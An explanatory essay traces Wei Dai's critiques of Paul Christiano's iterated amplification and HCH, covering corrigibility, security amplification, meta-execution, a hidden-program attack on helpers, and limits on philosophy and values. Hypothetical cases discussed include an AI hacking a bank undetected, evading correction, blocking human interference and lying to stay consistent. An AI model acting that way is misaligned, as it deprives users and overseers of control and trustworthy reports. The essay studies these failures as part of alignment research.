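# Wei Dai's critiques of iterated amplification and HCH

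## What is iterated amplification, and why did Wei Dai doubt it?

Iterated amplification (IDA, for "iterated distillation and amplification") is a proposal for training AI systems to do work that their trainers can neither do nor check. It comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who was at OpenAI when he published the main paper on it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for proposing the digital currency b-money in 1998 and for writing about decision theory and AI risk, became one of its most persistent critics. Between 2016 and 2019 he questioned it in posts and long comment threads, often debating Christiano.

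IDA is meant to provide a training signal for tasks that people can't reliably evaluate. A program can check who won a game of Go, and a person can say whether a photograph shows a cat, but nobody can reliably grade a proposed economic policy or the way someone manages security for a huge computer network. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call such tasks "beyond human scale". Developers could wait years to see whether the economy grew, but a model learns very slowly from feedback like that. In practice they fall back on a proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, and a system that optimises the proxy hard enough may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

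### The loop

Christiano's idea is to let the AI help the person who trains it. Call that person the overseer, or H, and call the current model $A_i$. Each round of training has two steps:

$$B_i = \mathrm{Amplify}(A_i), \qquad A_{i+1} = \mathrm{Distill}(B_i)$$

In amplification, H splits a question that is too hard to answer directly into subquestions, passes these to copies of $A_i$, and combines their answers. $B_i$ is this team of one person and many model copies. The team is slow and needs a lot of resources, but it should do somewhat better than $A_i$ alone. Distillation then trains a new model to give the team's answers quickly, and copies of that model assist H in the next round.

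At first the model answers at random, so H can answer only the questions that one person can answer unaided. The model learns those easy answers. H can then use it to answer parts of slightly harder questions, the model learns the answers to those questions, and so on. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how H chooses each subquestion and combines the replies, and they use it to generate the main model's training data.

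A small example shows why someone might expect this process to produce very capable models. Suppose H may ask ten subquestions and spends fifteen minutes on each question. The first team, $B_0$, is H alone, and $A_1$ learns to answer as H would in fifteen minutes. $B_1$ is H plus ten calls to $A_1$, which is equivalent to eleven people. $B_2$ is H plus ten calls to a model of that team, which is equivalent to 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 people. At depth $d$, the bottom row alone holds $10^d$ helpers. At depth six that is a million, and the whole tree represents about 280,000 hours of work, or about 140 working years. If distillation lost nothing, the next model would give the same answer in a single call, and H would never have spent more than fifteen minutes on any question.

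If the tree goes on without limit, the result is what Christiano calls HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of other such people, each of whom can consult others. Nobody could run HCH, but it defines the target of the training and bounds what IDA can achieve, so an objection to HCH counts against IDA even if the learning step works perfectly. The trained model only has to give the answers that the tree would have given, and it may do so without containing anything like a tree.

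### The comparison with AlphaZero

Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, treats DeepMind's Go program as a proof of concept for this loop. AlphaGo Zero's network suggests moves without searching ahead. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 steps of tree search, guided by those suggestions and an estimate of who is winning, and finds better moves than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict what the search will choose. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate.

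The comments on Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (2018) cite AlphaZero in response to a concern about how much computation iterated amplification would need. No program can explore an exponentially large tree of possibilities, but AlphaZero explores a small part of it, trains a network to imitate the result imperfectly, and uses that network at the leaves of the next search. The next search then in effect reaches deeper with the same amount of computation.

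In Go, though, the rules determine who wins however badly both sides play, and that result keeps the learning tied to the real game. IDA has no such external result, and its goal exists only in how H splits questions and weighs the replies. OpenAI wrote in its summary of the method that the technique behind AlphaGo Zero reinforces a training signal that already exists, while iterated amplification has to build one. Christiano also said clearly that tree search in pursuit of some simple real-world goal would not keep an AI aligned. He hoped that a different kind of amplification, closer to letting a well-meaning person think for longer, might.

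Christiano and colleagues tested whether the loop is stable without an outside check on its answers. They used five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a graph and applying a permutation of 64 numbers up to 64 times. Their models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. They needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while direct training needed tens of millions of examples. These results are decent evidence that the loop can remain stable, but they are not evidence about people, because a hand-written algorithm took the place of H and each problem had an exact decomposition that the researchers already knew. The researchers acknowledge this, and Dai's criticism starts from the role of people, which the experiments left out.

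### Why the result is supposed to be safe

Christiano wants the loop to produce a system that is powerful and still on the side of the person it serves. The debate calls this person the user, who need not be H. For this second goal, Christiano relies on corrigibility, a disposition to help the user and keep the user in control. In his *Corrigibility* (2017), an agent is corrigible if it helps him find and correct mistakes in how he built it, keeps him informed, helps him make better decisions and clarify his preferences, and leaves him in effective control of his resources.

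The argument for safety is an induction. H is corrigible to begin with. If $A_i$ is corrigible, then a team made of H and copies of $A_i$ should be corrigible too. If distillation copies that team faithfully, then $A_{i+1}$ is also corrigible. However many times the process is repeated, the last model is still corrigible.

The induction would fail if small errors accumulated over many rounds, so Christiano aimed for corrigibility rather than an exact copy of human values. An AI that pursues a slightly wrong copy of someone's values has a reason to resist correction, whereas a corrigible AI with the same error would help fix it because the person would want it fixed. Christiano describes a "broad basin of attraction" in which a system that starts close enough to what its overseer wants will drift closer, and only a large error will push it out of the basin.

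Corrigibility is closely related to "alignment" in Christiano's narrow sense, now usually called intent alignment. An AI is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants, even if it fails. An assistant that misreads a request and books the wrong flight is intent-aligned but incompetent, while one that books the wrong flight to earn a commission, and hides the fact, is neither aligned nor corrigible. Since people normally want to stay in control of their machines, an AI that is trying to do what they want will normally be corrigible too. Dai at first took corrigibility to include a good deal of skill at understanding the user, and part of his dispute with Christiano depended on this.

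Both steps of the induction can fail. Christiano granted in *Universality and security amplification* that a group of corrigible individuals may not be corrigible as a group, and that H would need to understand which ways of dividing up a task cause this. He also granted that a learned disposition gives no protection if the model learned it badly.

Christiano's claims for the finished product were modest too. He wanted an aligned counterpart to some known, unaligned way of training AI, about as capable and not much more expensive. William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, points out that Christiano did not promise an AI that never misunderstands its user, never does anything catastrophic, or can safely design its own successors. Christiano's standard for expense was demanding, though, because he wanted the proportional extra cost to shrink towards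 zero as systems grow more complex.

### From a day of thought to a handful of words

H's job changed early on, and people who miss the change tend to argue about two different proposals. In March 2016, Dai described the first agent in the chain as a human upload, a person's mind running on a computer, with one day to think. This H reads the whole task and can use everything a person knows to work on it. Dai says the change came in October 2016, with an idea called security amplification.

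The idea addresses a weakness in H, which is that some message might turn a well-meaning person against the project, such as a clever but wrong philosophical argument or a blackmail threat. Christiano calls this an attack. If one of ten copies of H goes wrong by chance, as each might on one day in a million, the other nine can outvote it. But voting doesn't stop an attack, because an argument that persuades one copy will persuade all ten. An attack can also enter a tree of a million helpers through any one of them, and the corrupted copy can then pass it on.

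Christiano's remedy is to keep each helper from reading anything complicated enough to be an attack. He defines the complexity of a question Q as $k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$, where $\mu(Q)$ is the probability that a person using some well-meaning method to pick questions at random would pick Q. Suppose the simplest attack on a person has complexity $k_A$, and helpers can split every question into pieces of some lower complexity $k_0$. Then a group can process a message that would corrupt any one of its members, because each member sees only a harmless fragment. Groups made of such groups should be even harder to attack. Christiano called this definition of complexity provisional and expected to find a better one.

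The fragments have to be small enough to limit how many different inputs H could ever face. Christiano felt fairly safe with about $10^8$ possible inputs and quite unsafe with $10^{30}$. The lower figure is roughly what a team could test. Ten people who each produce a question every thirty seconds get through about two million in a year, and if they deliberately look for attacks, they should find them ten to a thousand times as often as by chance. Saunders calculated that the two figures correspond to phrases of two to seven words from a vocabulary of 10,000, or to between 6 and 24 pixels of a coarse grey image. He also noted that with so few possible inputs, one could write down H's response to each in advance and replace the person with a lookup table. Anyone who doubts that a vast number of lookup tables could do a task should therefore doubt that this version of IDA could do it.

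Saunders named the two designs high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, reads as much of the task as the time allows, and mainly has to want to help. Developers could try some version of this today, and it draws on the full range of human common sense, but one corrupted copy could spread its corruption through the tree. A low-bandwidth overseer is much harder to corrupt, but people must work out explicitly, in advance, how to split tasks and philosophical reasoning into tiny pieces without losing competence or corrigibility. Saunders concluded that the low-bandwidth system learns from explicit instructions that humans write on how to reason, instead of learning to reason from humans directly.

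Saunders wrote the post partly to warn against double counting. A reader may find IDA plausible because the high-bandwidth version is easy to picture, then be further reassured by Christiano's optimism, which in Saunders's reading was mostly about the low-bandwidth version. Working this out made Saunders more nervous about the whole approach, and he credited Dai's comments with helping him see it. The high-bandwidth version remained an option, since Christiano thought other techniques might make the final model safe even if its overseer was not.

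### What Dai doubted

Dai's best-known objection is to giving each helper only a tiny input. People know far more about language and one another than they can put into words, and they use that knowledge only when they see a task whole. Helpers who see only fragments may lose it, along with the understanding they need to be helpful. The loss would also make the system perform worse, so a less careful developer who didn't divide tasks this way would end up with the stronger AI. Christiano had offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and half of that prize went to Dai's post on the subject and the discussion around it.

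Larger fragments would not remove Dai's other doubts. An AI and its user will face philosophical questions, about ethics or the right way to make decisions, that nobody yet knows how to answer and that many people would not recognise as open. Human judgment and values can also fail under manipulation, in unfamiliar conditions, or when someone gains great power. Dai calls these human safety problems, and they matter for IDA because it depends on both H and the user.

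Dai still had doubts about IDA in November 2025, when he included it in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of problems in AI risk that he had tried to make clear to himself and others. The entry, "IDA (and many scattered comments)", appears among problems with specific philosophical and alignment ideas. It almost certainly links to Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), the post that won the prize money. That post's page shows an incoming link from the 2025 list, and no other entry fits its subject. Dai remained unconvinced by the fixes Christiano had tried in the meantime. He listed manipulation, unfamiliar conditions and the corrupting effect of power separately, under human-AI safety, where they apply to any AI that depends on human judgment, however its developers trained it.

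## Can a careful assistant be built from people who each see a small piece of the task?

Christiano's attempt to build such an assistant uses meta-execution. Its basic unit is a message, a short text that can contain pointers to other messages or to other helpers. Suppose the task is to find the smallest number in a long list. The first helper reads a question about "[list]", where the bracketed word is a pointer. When the helper follows it, they see only that the list has a first element, [green], and a remainder, [purple]. The helper asks a second helper for the smallest element of [purple], asks a third whether that answer is smaller than [green], and replies with a pointer to the smaller of the two. Even if the list has a million entries, no helper reads more than a line of it.

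A tree of messages can represent a book, a photograph or a description of what somebody wants. Each helper can do only four things: follow a pointer, start a new helper, send a helper a message and read the reply, or finish by replying. Following a pointer or sending a message uses one unit of a fixed budget, perhaps a billion units for the whole job, and a helper with no budget left has to reply at once. Nobody can change a message once it exists, so helpers never need to know who else depends on it and only have to decide what reply would be accurate and helpful.

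The reason for all this is security amplification, which works only if splitting a question produces simpler ones, meaning questions that a well-meaning person would be more likely to pick at random. *Universality and security amplification* gives a rough argument that splitting can do this. The subquestion "when did [a] happen?" could arise from asking whether [a] caused the Great Depression, or from asking whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Suppose every question splits into $N$ subquestions, and the random process spends half its time picking a question and then outputting one of its subquestions. The probability of a subquestion $Q'$ is then at least

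$$\mu(Q') \ge \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i)$$

where the $Q_i$ are all the questions that lead to $Q'$. If the question that somebody actually asked makes up less than $1/2N$ of that sum, then $Q'$ is more probable than the original question, and therefore simpler. With sixteen subquestions the threshold is 1/32, so each subquestion has to drop about five bits of information about where it came from. The protection comes from throwing context away, and Dai's objection is that a careful assistant needs the context.

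Eric Langlois raised a different problem in the comments on *Prize for probable problems*. Steps that are harmless individually may be harmful in combination. Meta-execution is Turing complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation, because one pointer can hold a Turing machine's tape and another the position of its head. Langlois suspected that any version good enough to answer general questions would also run a program hidden in its input, since computer systems often acquire this ability by accident. In return-oriented programming, for example, attackers take over a program by chaining together scraps of its own code. Each helper could perform a harmless step while the group ran the attacker's program. Developers might have to hope that such inputs are hard to find, and Saunders pointed out that helpers who see very little may also be worse at noticing them. Christiano awarded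 this argument $3,000 of his $10,000 prize.

### What a translator can't pass on

Christiano describes the person in this scheme as an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries. A billion possibilities is about 30 bits, or about eleven words of ordinary, predictable English at the rates Saunders used in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*.

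Dai used translation to show what such an overseer loses. A good translator has learned from a huge number of sentences, but can use that knowledge only by reading and translating a sentence, not by answering questions about one word at a time. If no translator may see the whole sentence, the translation gets worse. Christiano wrote that after enough rounds, the system might know no French at all and have only advice such as "consult a dictionary" to follow.

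He was willing to accept this. He cared about whether impoverished overseers are still universal, meaning that enough of them working together could become arbitrarily capable. Their responses would then form a small "core" for reasoning, and the system could learn French later from outside sources.

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai argued that the loss goes beyond skills like French. To divide up a request well, a helper has to understand what the person meant and want to help them, and both may depend on knowledge that people can't consciously access, as a translator's skill does. Dai wrote that when he tries to be corrigible, he builds a model of the user from everything he knows about them and about people in general. He uses it to work out what the request means, then looks for an action that balances the request against the user's values and, most importantly, keeps the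 user in control. He couldn't write down how he does most of this. An overseer who lacked this ability would take requests too literally without realising it, because people with a shallow grasp of a language often can't tell that a sentence is ambiguous.

Dai saw two problems with having the system learn to be helpful later, from books, videos and questions to people. First, the early helpers would contribute little except following literal instructions, so it was unclear why anyone should prefer them to ordinary machine learning. Second, the outside people would be as easy to corrupt as the overseer. If the system learned from them in large pieces, it might corrupt them and then learn a corrupted version of helpfulness, but if it learned in small pieces, it would miss some of the information. He therefore saw no safe way for the system to learn corrigibility.

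Christiano had some evidence that people who each see a fragment can together reproduce a skill nobody can explain. Saunders quotes his account of a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows, in front of a judge who can't see it. One says that it shows a cat because the ears are pointy, supports that by saying that two lines meet at 60 degrees, and so on until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds Christiano believed that an honest debater can win quite easily, and that amplification could follow the same chain in reverse, from pixels up to the cat. But the debaters chose their claims by looking at the whole picture, so the game is decent evidence that people who see only fragments can check a classification, but weaker evidence that they can find one.

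### Does a careful assistant have to understand people?

Christiano's main reply was that Dai had asked too much of corrigibility. In Dai's test case, he asks an AI to make some money, and it hacks into his bank undetected, not knowing that this is against his morals. Christiano didn't consider this incorrigible, but said it would be if the AI avoided detection because it knew Dai would otherwise correct it, or if it cut back its usual ways of getting feedback. Such failures require the AI to act against its user, so he thought they were much easier to rule out than ignorance. He called the bank hack a competence failure that developers could probably avoid, and said it was not nearly severe enough to push a system out of the basin of attraction.

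Saunders classified the case differently, as one where the AI had optimised a rough model of the user's morals too hard. He thought the AI could have avoided this without knowing any more about those morals, as long as it knew that optimising a rough model is dangerous and asked the user.

In Christiano's view, the core needs to avoid incorrigible optimisation as it grows, and to become more competent with amplification, including at modelling the user and detecting ambiguity. It doesn't need those skills at the start, and he was not optimistic about finding a core that already had them.

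Incorrigible optimisation can start from innocent steps. A helper might ask for a description of the user's values, then ask what behaviour is best according to those values. The description is only a guess, but the helper is now treating it as final, so a plan that stops the user from correcting it could look attractive. Christiano would have the helper ask what to do *given that* this is the best guess about the user's values, which leaves a reason to find out more. He also wanted helpers to notice when a plan includes a step like making sure that the human can't interfere. Even a helper asking for the fastest way to make toast should also ask about the drawbacks. He admitted that he didn't know exactly what an overseer has to do to stay corrigible.

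It's also unclear how anyone would check. In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objected that no list of forbidden techniques can be complete if an AI can talk anyone into anything during a pleasant conversation. Christiano answered in the comments that the user could ask the AI what it was trying to achieve. If it said it wanted to change his mind about something, he would tell it to stop. If it lied, he could ask related questions, and it would have to tell more and more lies to keep its answers consistent. He thought this could separate corrigible systems from incorrigible ones with few borderline cases, though he offered it as an intuition, not a finished definition.

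Dai accepted that he had "seriously misunderstood" the term and added a note to the top of his post. But he pointed out that Christiano's list of corrigible behaviour includes helping people make better decisions and clarify their preferences, which seems to require near-human skill at understanding them. Christiano replied that he meant helping as well as the AI could, whatever its level of skill, and agreed that his writing had been unclear. He called the post a reasonable response to what he had published, and "a reasonable but not decisive objection" to his current best guess about how amplification could work.

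Dai hadn't entered the post for Christiano's prize, but Christiano asked whether he could consider it anyway, and it received the largest share, $5,000. The remaining $2,000 went to Saunders for explaining high- and low-bandwidth oversight, which Christiano counted as a clarification rather than a new objection. Dai's post developed a worry that Christiano had already listed in his announcement, that some important parts of thinking might be too big to learn safely from a human and yet impossible to split safely.

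The correction moved the dispute from motives to competence. Dai still wanted to know how much an amplified, impoverished overseer could learn about helping people, and whether that would be enough to attract users and let them compete with people who use malign AIs. He also worried that an AI overseen this way would make more mistakes than a human assistant when it first reached human level, because it had started without a human's built-in understanding of other humans. Christiano didn't expect this, because he thought skill at modelling people would depend mostly on the trained model's capacity and how it used that capacity, and less on the early stages of amplification.

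Saunders hoped that preparation could make up for some of the lost knowledge. The limits apply to what an overseer reads on the job, so researchers could spend as long as they liked beforehand writing a manual, training people to follow it and testing whether they could be tricked. Dai replied that a person who detects ambiguities by following a manual, one tiny input at a time, is a "human transistor" carrying out an algorithm by hand. He asked why researchers who can write the algorithm wouldn't run it on a computer instead.

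Christiano replied that the algorithm might be correct but exponentially slow, in which case amplification could make it usable, and that people with small inputs can still express much more than hand-written code can. He also came close to agreeing. If IDA works at all, he thought there was about a 50% chance that it would use an explicit core that researchers understand, with no need for a person in the overseer's role.

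### Twenty words about restless children

To see whether competence would grow, Dai asked Christiano to work through an example in which helpers find the meaning of one sentence. He chose this sentence for its subtle ambiguity: "Some of the undisciplined children in his class couldn't sit still for more than ..."

Christiano's top-level helper tries every way of cutting the sentence in two. Twenty words allow 19 cuts. For each cut, the helper asks three questions:

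1. What are the most plausible meanings of the first part, and how plausible is each?
2. What are the most plausible meanings of the second part, and how plausible is each?
3. For every pair of those meanings, what could the two parts mean together, and how plausible is that?

One of the cuts splits the sentence after "class". The answer for the first part describes a noun phrase that refers to certain children and implies certain things about them. The answer for the second describes a verb phrase that implies something about whatever it describes. Both answers contain pointers, so the helper can combine them without reading them in full. To judge how plausible a combination is, other helpers ask what would follow if it were true, how else a speaker could have said it, and how likely anyone is to want to say it.

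This finds the literal meaning, that some of the undisciplined children couldn't sit still. The sentence could also mean that undisciplined children in the group generally tended not to be able to sit still. Christiano said that the helpers would have to go much deeper to find this second meaning, by searching a large database for similar usages or by looking for nearby meanings that a speaker might have confused with the literal one. He wasn't sure that anything less would work. So the method can probably find the second meaning, but it would take a large search to find something a fluent reader may see at once.

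Christiano also said that running the whole tree is exponentially slow. If helpers never reuse an answer, they ask what some phrase means $3^{19}$ (about 1.2 billion) times for this sentence. But the sentence contains only 210 different runs of consecutive words, and a model that had already learned what short phrases mean could answer most of those questions directly. This is why the scheme needs distillation between rounds of amplification.

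### Who corrects the tree?

Dai then asked what happens when H is wrong about something. A neural network that mistranslates a sentence can learn from the correction, because backpropagation computes how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts them all. In IDA, H stays the same, and the error could be anywhere in an enormous tree.

Saunders suggested running several versions of each question with different approaches or random seeds. Dai pointed out that this would catch occasional slips but not mistakes that every H shared, for example because linguists as a whole had got some concept wrong. Saunders then proposed an analogue of backpropagation. The system would start from the final answer as corrected by feedback, work out how each subanswer would have to change to make that answer right, and then do the same for each of those subanswers. One pass would take about as long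 as running the tree forwards. If the system broke a vase because no helper knew that vases break, this process could identify the missing fact and add it to a database for helpers to look up next time.

Dai doubted that this would work for language. A programmer who debugs translation software can tell by intuition whether an intermediate result makes sense, but helpers in meta-execution have had to give up that intuition. The mistake might also be in how a helper combined the subanswers, or several different changes might explain the same error. Saunders thought that a well-designed tree could avoid some of these problems, but agreed that he wasn't sure they were on the right track.

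Christiano didn't expect to use a mechanism like this. He would add the failure to a store of experience and trust whatever process makes decisions from that store. He wanted the system to make fewer errors than a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards, but not necessarily to fix them the way that agent does. Dai asked what would happen if H had never heard of implicature, linguists' term for what a speaker suggests without saying. The system would have to invent the concept, and if it can do that, it can presumably do science in general. Then nobody could show that meta-execution fails at a particular task, because its defenders could always reply that it will invent the tools it needs.

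Christiano answered that a reinforcement learning agent doesn't rely on scientific research, and that the goal of IDA should be to find a safe version of whatever mechanism the agent uses. He said some guessing and checking is unavoidable, but searching for trees that happen to do well brings back all the normal problems of machine learning. He wasn't sure what the mechanism should look like, so Dai's question never got a worked answer.

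### Aligned or state of the art?

The sentence example suggested another problem to Dai. A model that translates by meta-execution has to learn linguistics along the way. In 2018 machine learning could learn to translate but, as far as Dai knew, could not learn to apply linguistics well enough to recreate that ability. A system that has to learn the harder skill first will fall behind one that learns the easier one directly.

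Christiano agreed that, in general, the method works only if learning all the subtasks isn't much harder than learning the task. A commenter offered a case that seems to violate this restriction, in which the task is to predict a property of a given molecule. If H knows quantum mechanics, one subtask is to simulate the molecule, which is much harder to learn than the prediction. If H doesn't, one subtask is to invent quantum mechanics. Christiano replied that the helpers don't need quantum mechanics and should look for whatever structure lets an ordinary learner make the prediction. That structure may be an opaque rule of thumb that happens to work, and developers would then need a separate argument that using it is safe.

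Creative insight raises the same difficulty. Someone who has thought about a problem for months may suddenly see the answer but can't say how they searched for it, so they can't divide the search among helpers. An AI trained by reinforcement learning in increasingly hard environments could develop its own ways of searching without having to explain them. Dai concluded that IDA could be aligned if it broke tasks down far enough, or achieve state-of-the-art performance if it didn't, but not both.

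Christiano first answered that a system can learn to search by alternating search with distillation, as AlphaZero does. Saunders illustrated this with a search for a string of ones and zeros. There are $2^d$ strings of length $d$, so the first system can try them all only when $d$ is small. A distilled model learns from those searches which branches are rarely worth exploring. The next system uses the model to skip those branches, so it can handle longer strings with less computation than a full search would take. The process then repeats with still longer strings.

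This works only if what the model learned on short strings helps with longer ones. Suppose it learned a rule for guessing the first digit. A helper with a string one digit longer sets the first digit and gives the rest to copies of the model, so the rule no longer helps. Saunders proposed having the model also estimate how likely each partial string is to lead to a solution, so that helpers can try the most promising branch first. He said this improves the average case but not the worst case, and he wasn't sure it solved the problem entirely.

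Christiano also limited his goal to matching particular learning algorithms, such as the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaZero, rather than every method that might make an AI stronger. He excluded learning directly from people because people are a data source that can go wrong, and he thought developers would have to deal with each such source separately. Dai asked whether this was cheating, since a rival could run IDA itself with larger pieces and get a more capable system, and a powerful reinforcement learning agent could learn to imitate any other kind of AI. Christiano replied that he only had to match the learning algorithm, not everything the agent might later decide to do. The reply is consistent, but it concedes much of Dai's practical point, because a rival who doesn't care about safety has no reason to stay within those limits.

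Even against those algorithms, Christiano set himself the hard target of a sublinear overhead, which shrinks relative to the resources the unaligned AI uses as the AI grows more complex. An overhead that stayed a constant proportion of those resources, even one equal to them, would have made him pessimistic, and he said that an argument for it would qualify for the prize. An overhead that grew faster than those resources would mean doom. Nobody in these discussions showed that IDA could meet the target.

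### Programming by nudging

In 2019 Dai returned to the question of performance, this time looking at training. To judge the model during distillation, H needs to have the information the model has, which Christiano calls informed oversight. *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define what this requires. It calls a question-answering system "ascription universal" if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation, and the alignment of IDA largely depends on whether HCH has this property.

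Alex Zhu doubted that HCH, whose members put every step into words, could match an AI that worked by intuition, as the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan often did. Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the AI to find out why its intuitions work, then reproduce them. But if H understands everything in the model, and training changes the model in small steps, then H is in effect writing a program by hand, starting from a random one and adjusting it gradually. Dai asked whether these were good analogies. If they are, IDA is a very restricted form of programming. It would probably lose to AIs that write programs more freely, and those would presumably lose to machine learning without safety constraints.

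The person answering Dai replied that H doesn't have to understand that much. H may trust an intuition simply because it has worked, and has to look further only if the intuition draws on facts that past results can't confirm. For example, fitting a line to data with linear regression probably uses no knowledge that the user lacks, yet it is much easier than designing the same model by hand. Dai objected that H might still give a probability of almost 50% to the idea that a process gives true answers only when H can check them. The other person replied that this becomes catastrophic only if the process is trying to push the system off course, for example by earning H's trust to exploit it later. H therefore has to know enough to rule that out, and the person answering Dai agreed that the definition was still fuzzy about how much that is.

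## Can the system rely on human judgment about philosophy and values?

Dai's doubts about philosophy are older than his objection to small inputs. In March 2016, he and Christiano argued about ALBA, an early form of IDA, in a LessWrong discussion called *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. Dai thought people who kept control of powerful AI could still cause a disaster if they held wrong philosophical views. Christiano was aiming for what he called a "lower bar". His AI would want to defer to humans on philosophy, and would have a rough idea of how people want to reflect and handle uncertainty in the meantime.

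He compared this AI to an employee who is bad at philosophy but thinks a hundred times faster than the employer. The employee can still pass philosophical questions to the employer, but the employer answers slowly, so the employee will often have to act on rough guesses about the employer's views. How much harm this does depends on how soon the answers matter.

Dai asked how the employee would recognise a philosophical problem. Most people have little idea that they should be uncertain about ethics, decision theory or what counts as knowledge, so it wouldn't occur to them to ask. Developers might teach an AI to flag problems that philosophers discuss today, but not those that nobody has noticed yet.

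Dai also asked what share of humans could train such an AI without falling for wrong but persuasive arguments, and guessed that the answer was probably zero. Christiano replied that hardly anyone would need to train it, because specialists would oversee the AI and everyone else would use it, much as Facebook's trainers steered its assistant M. Dai said that if he couldn't control the AI himself, he would worry about being cheated or left behind, and would be tempted by a less safe design that claimed to serve him directly. Christiano thought this would differ little from the way people already depend on software developers.

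### An offer to merge

Dai then described a case in which asking a human for guidance doesn't help much. A trading partner sends your AI a proposal to merge the two sides' AI systems and share resources. The proposal includes a design for the joint AI and arguments that this design is safer, more efficient, and divides control fairly according to each side's current bargaining power. The partner also claims that delay would be harmful. Your AI is falling behind in technology and scale, so your bargaining power is dropping, slowly on the AI's timescale but quickly on yours.

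Your AI finds no obvious flaw. But it can't tell whether you would still call the deal fair after long reflection, or whether the new design would preserve your values, so it asks you. It also warns you not to read the arguments yourself, because a superintelligent AI wrote them and they might take over your mind. You then have to quickly answer a question your AI couldn't settle, without reading the arguments for either side.

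To relieve the time pressure, Christiano proposed generating cases like this in advance, so that people could give their philosophical input during training. This works if the most powerful learning algorithms can learn good enough answers. If they can't, he thought the pressure would be hard to avoid by any method, since people would probably be even worse at writing an algorithm for philosophy by hand. He wasn't sure his proposal would work, and it would help least with the arguments Dai feared most, the ones nobody had thought to include.

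He also rejected the idea that a method for controlling AI has to make progress in philosophy. He saw two separate problems. Handing civilisation over to AI might permanently distort its values, which he considered the largest existential risk by a fair margin, and people need philosophical understanding to make good decisions in the near future. He argued that solving both would be at most twice as good as solving the more important one, and that as long as people stay in control, they don't have to settle their philosophical questions before they build AI. In another exchange he guessed that the direct harm from philosophical mistakes would be modest over the next "subjective century", meaning a hundred years' worth of thinking.

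The merger doesn't fit this separation well, because someone who made a mistake about fairness would give control away. Christiano accepted bargaining as an exception, but otherwise couldn't see how a philosophical error would make someone lose control unless they gave it up for philosophical reasons. He hadn't previously thought of bargaining as a source of competitive advantage and wanted to think about it more, though he still doubted that the loss was large.

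Dai also worried about a kind of disaster that could happen without a rival. Some people are confident in mistaken ethical views, and an obedient AI would give them enormous power. Someone who can act as a god inside their own simulation may never discover the mistake, and the power may distort their thinking further.

### Could HCH do philosophy?

Even if one person can't answer such questions in time, perhaps an unlimited tree of people could. Whether it could depends on what philosophers do when they make progress, which Dai tried to describe in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). He starts from the idea that philosophy is how people approach confusing questions for which they have no established method. Philosophy may be able to solve any kind of problem, but it is very slow, and some of its problems have stayed open for thousands of years.

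Dai uses complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to compare philosophy with mathematics. A mathematical dispute normally ends when somebody produces a proof that others can check. Harder problems involve several turns of argument:

$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3 \cdots Q\,x_k\;\; \varphi(x_1,\dots,x_k)$$

In words, there is an argument $x_1$ such that for every reply $x_2$ there is an answer $x_3$, and so on for $k$ turns, and the whole exchange passes a quick check $\varphi$. The last quantifier $Q$ is "there is" if $k$ is odd and "for every" if $k$ is even. Mathematical proof corresponds to $k = 1$, and larger values of $k$ give the higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy.

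Dai suspects that no fixed number of turns would settle every philosophical problem. In December 2018 he had warned that several approaches to alignment would mainly speed up intellectual work that resembles the lower levels of the hierarchy, so technology would advance faster than philosophy even if every AI were trying to help. HCH has no limit on depth, but training a real system has to stop after some number of rounds. The comparison is only an analogy, and nobody has shown that philosophy belongs in the hierarchy, or at what level.

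His other argument is easier to apply to HCH. He divided philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and revising how one does both in response to past arguments. Machine learning might capture the evaluation, and developers could then search for the arguments that score best. But new philosophical ideas are too rare to provide much training data, and the revision happens in people's heads, where nobody can record it. Dai didn't see how anyone could be confident that it was safe to leave out the proposing and revising.

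HCH is made of people, so it can still propose and evaluate ideas as people do. It has more trouble reproducing the gradual change in a person who works on a problem for twenty years, because each person in it thinks for only fifteen minutes, or even a day, and can pass on only what they put into words. Alex Zhu's question about Ramanujan raised a similar difficulty, but mathematicians could at least check Ramanujan's results afterwards.

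One commenter called HCH a good candidate for a reasoning process to trust once its bugs were fixed, and also proposed building many models of philosophical reasoning and acting only on answers acceptable under most of them. Dai considered this much riskier than what he had in mind, because all the models might fail on a class of problems nobody yet knows about. He would prefer to understand philosophy at least as well as people now understand mathematics or science. Failing that, he would put some of the best philosophers and AI researchers somewhere safe, with no time pressure, and let them choose what to delegate. This group would resemble HCH without the short time limit on each person.

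Later writers have continued to work on the missing theory. Ruthenis argues in the prize-winning essay *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* that philosophy and wisdom still lack definitions precise enough to tell a successful attempt from a failed one, and proposes some. In *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, Dai discusses whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science.

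### Improvised values and the option to ask

An AI also needs a way to work out what its user values, and in 2018 Dai asked Christiano where that method would come from. Researchers could develop a theory of value and teach it to H, the system could develop one before learning anyone's values, or it could improvise. Christiano expected it to improvise. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* he imagined notes saying that in certain situations the user mostly cares about one thing, but that this might change if the AI could influence something else. He thought the AI would be in much the same position as people, who also start with informal ideas about their values and make them more precise over time.

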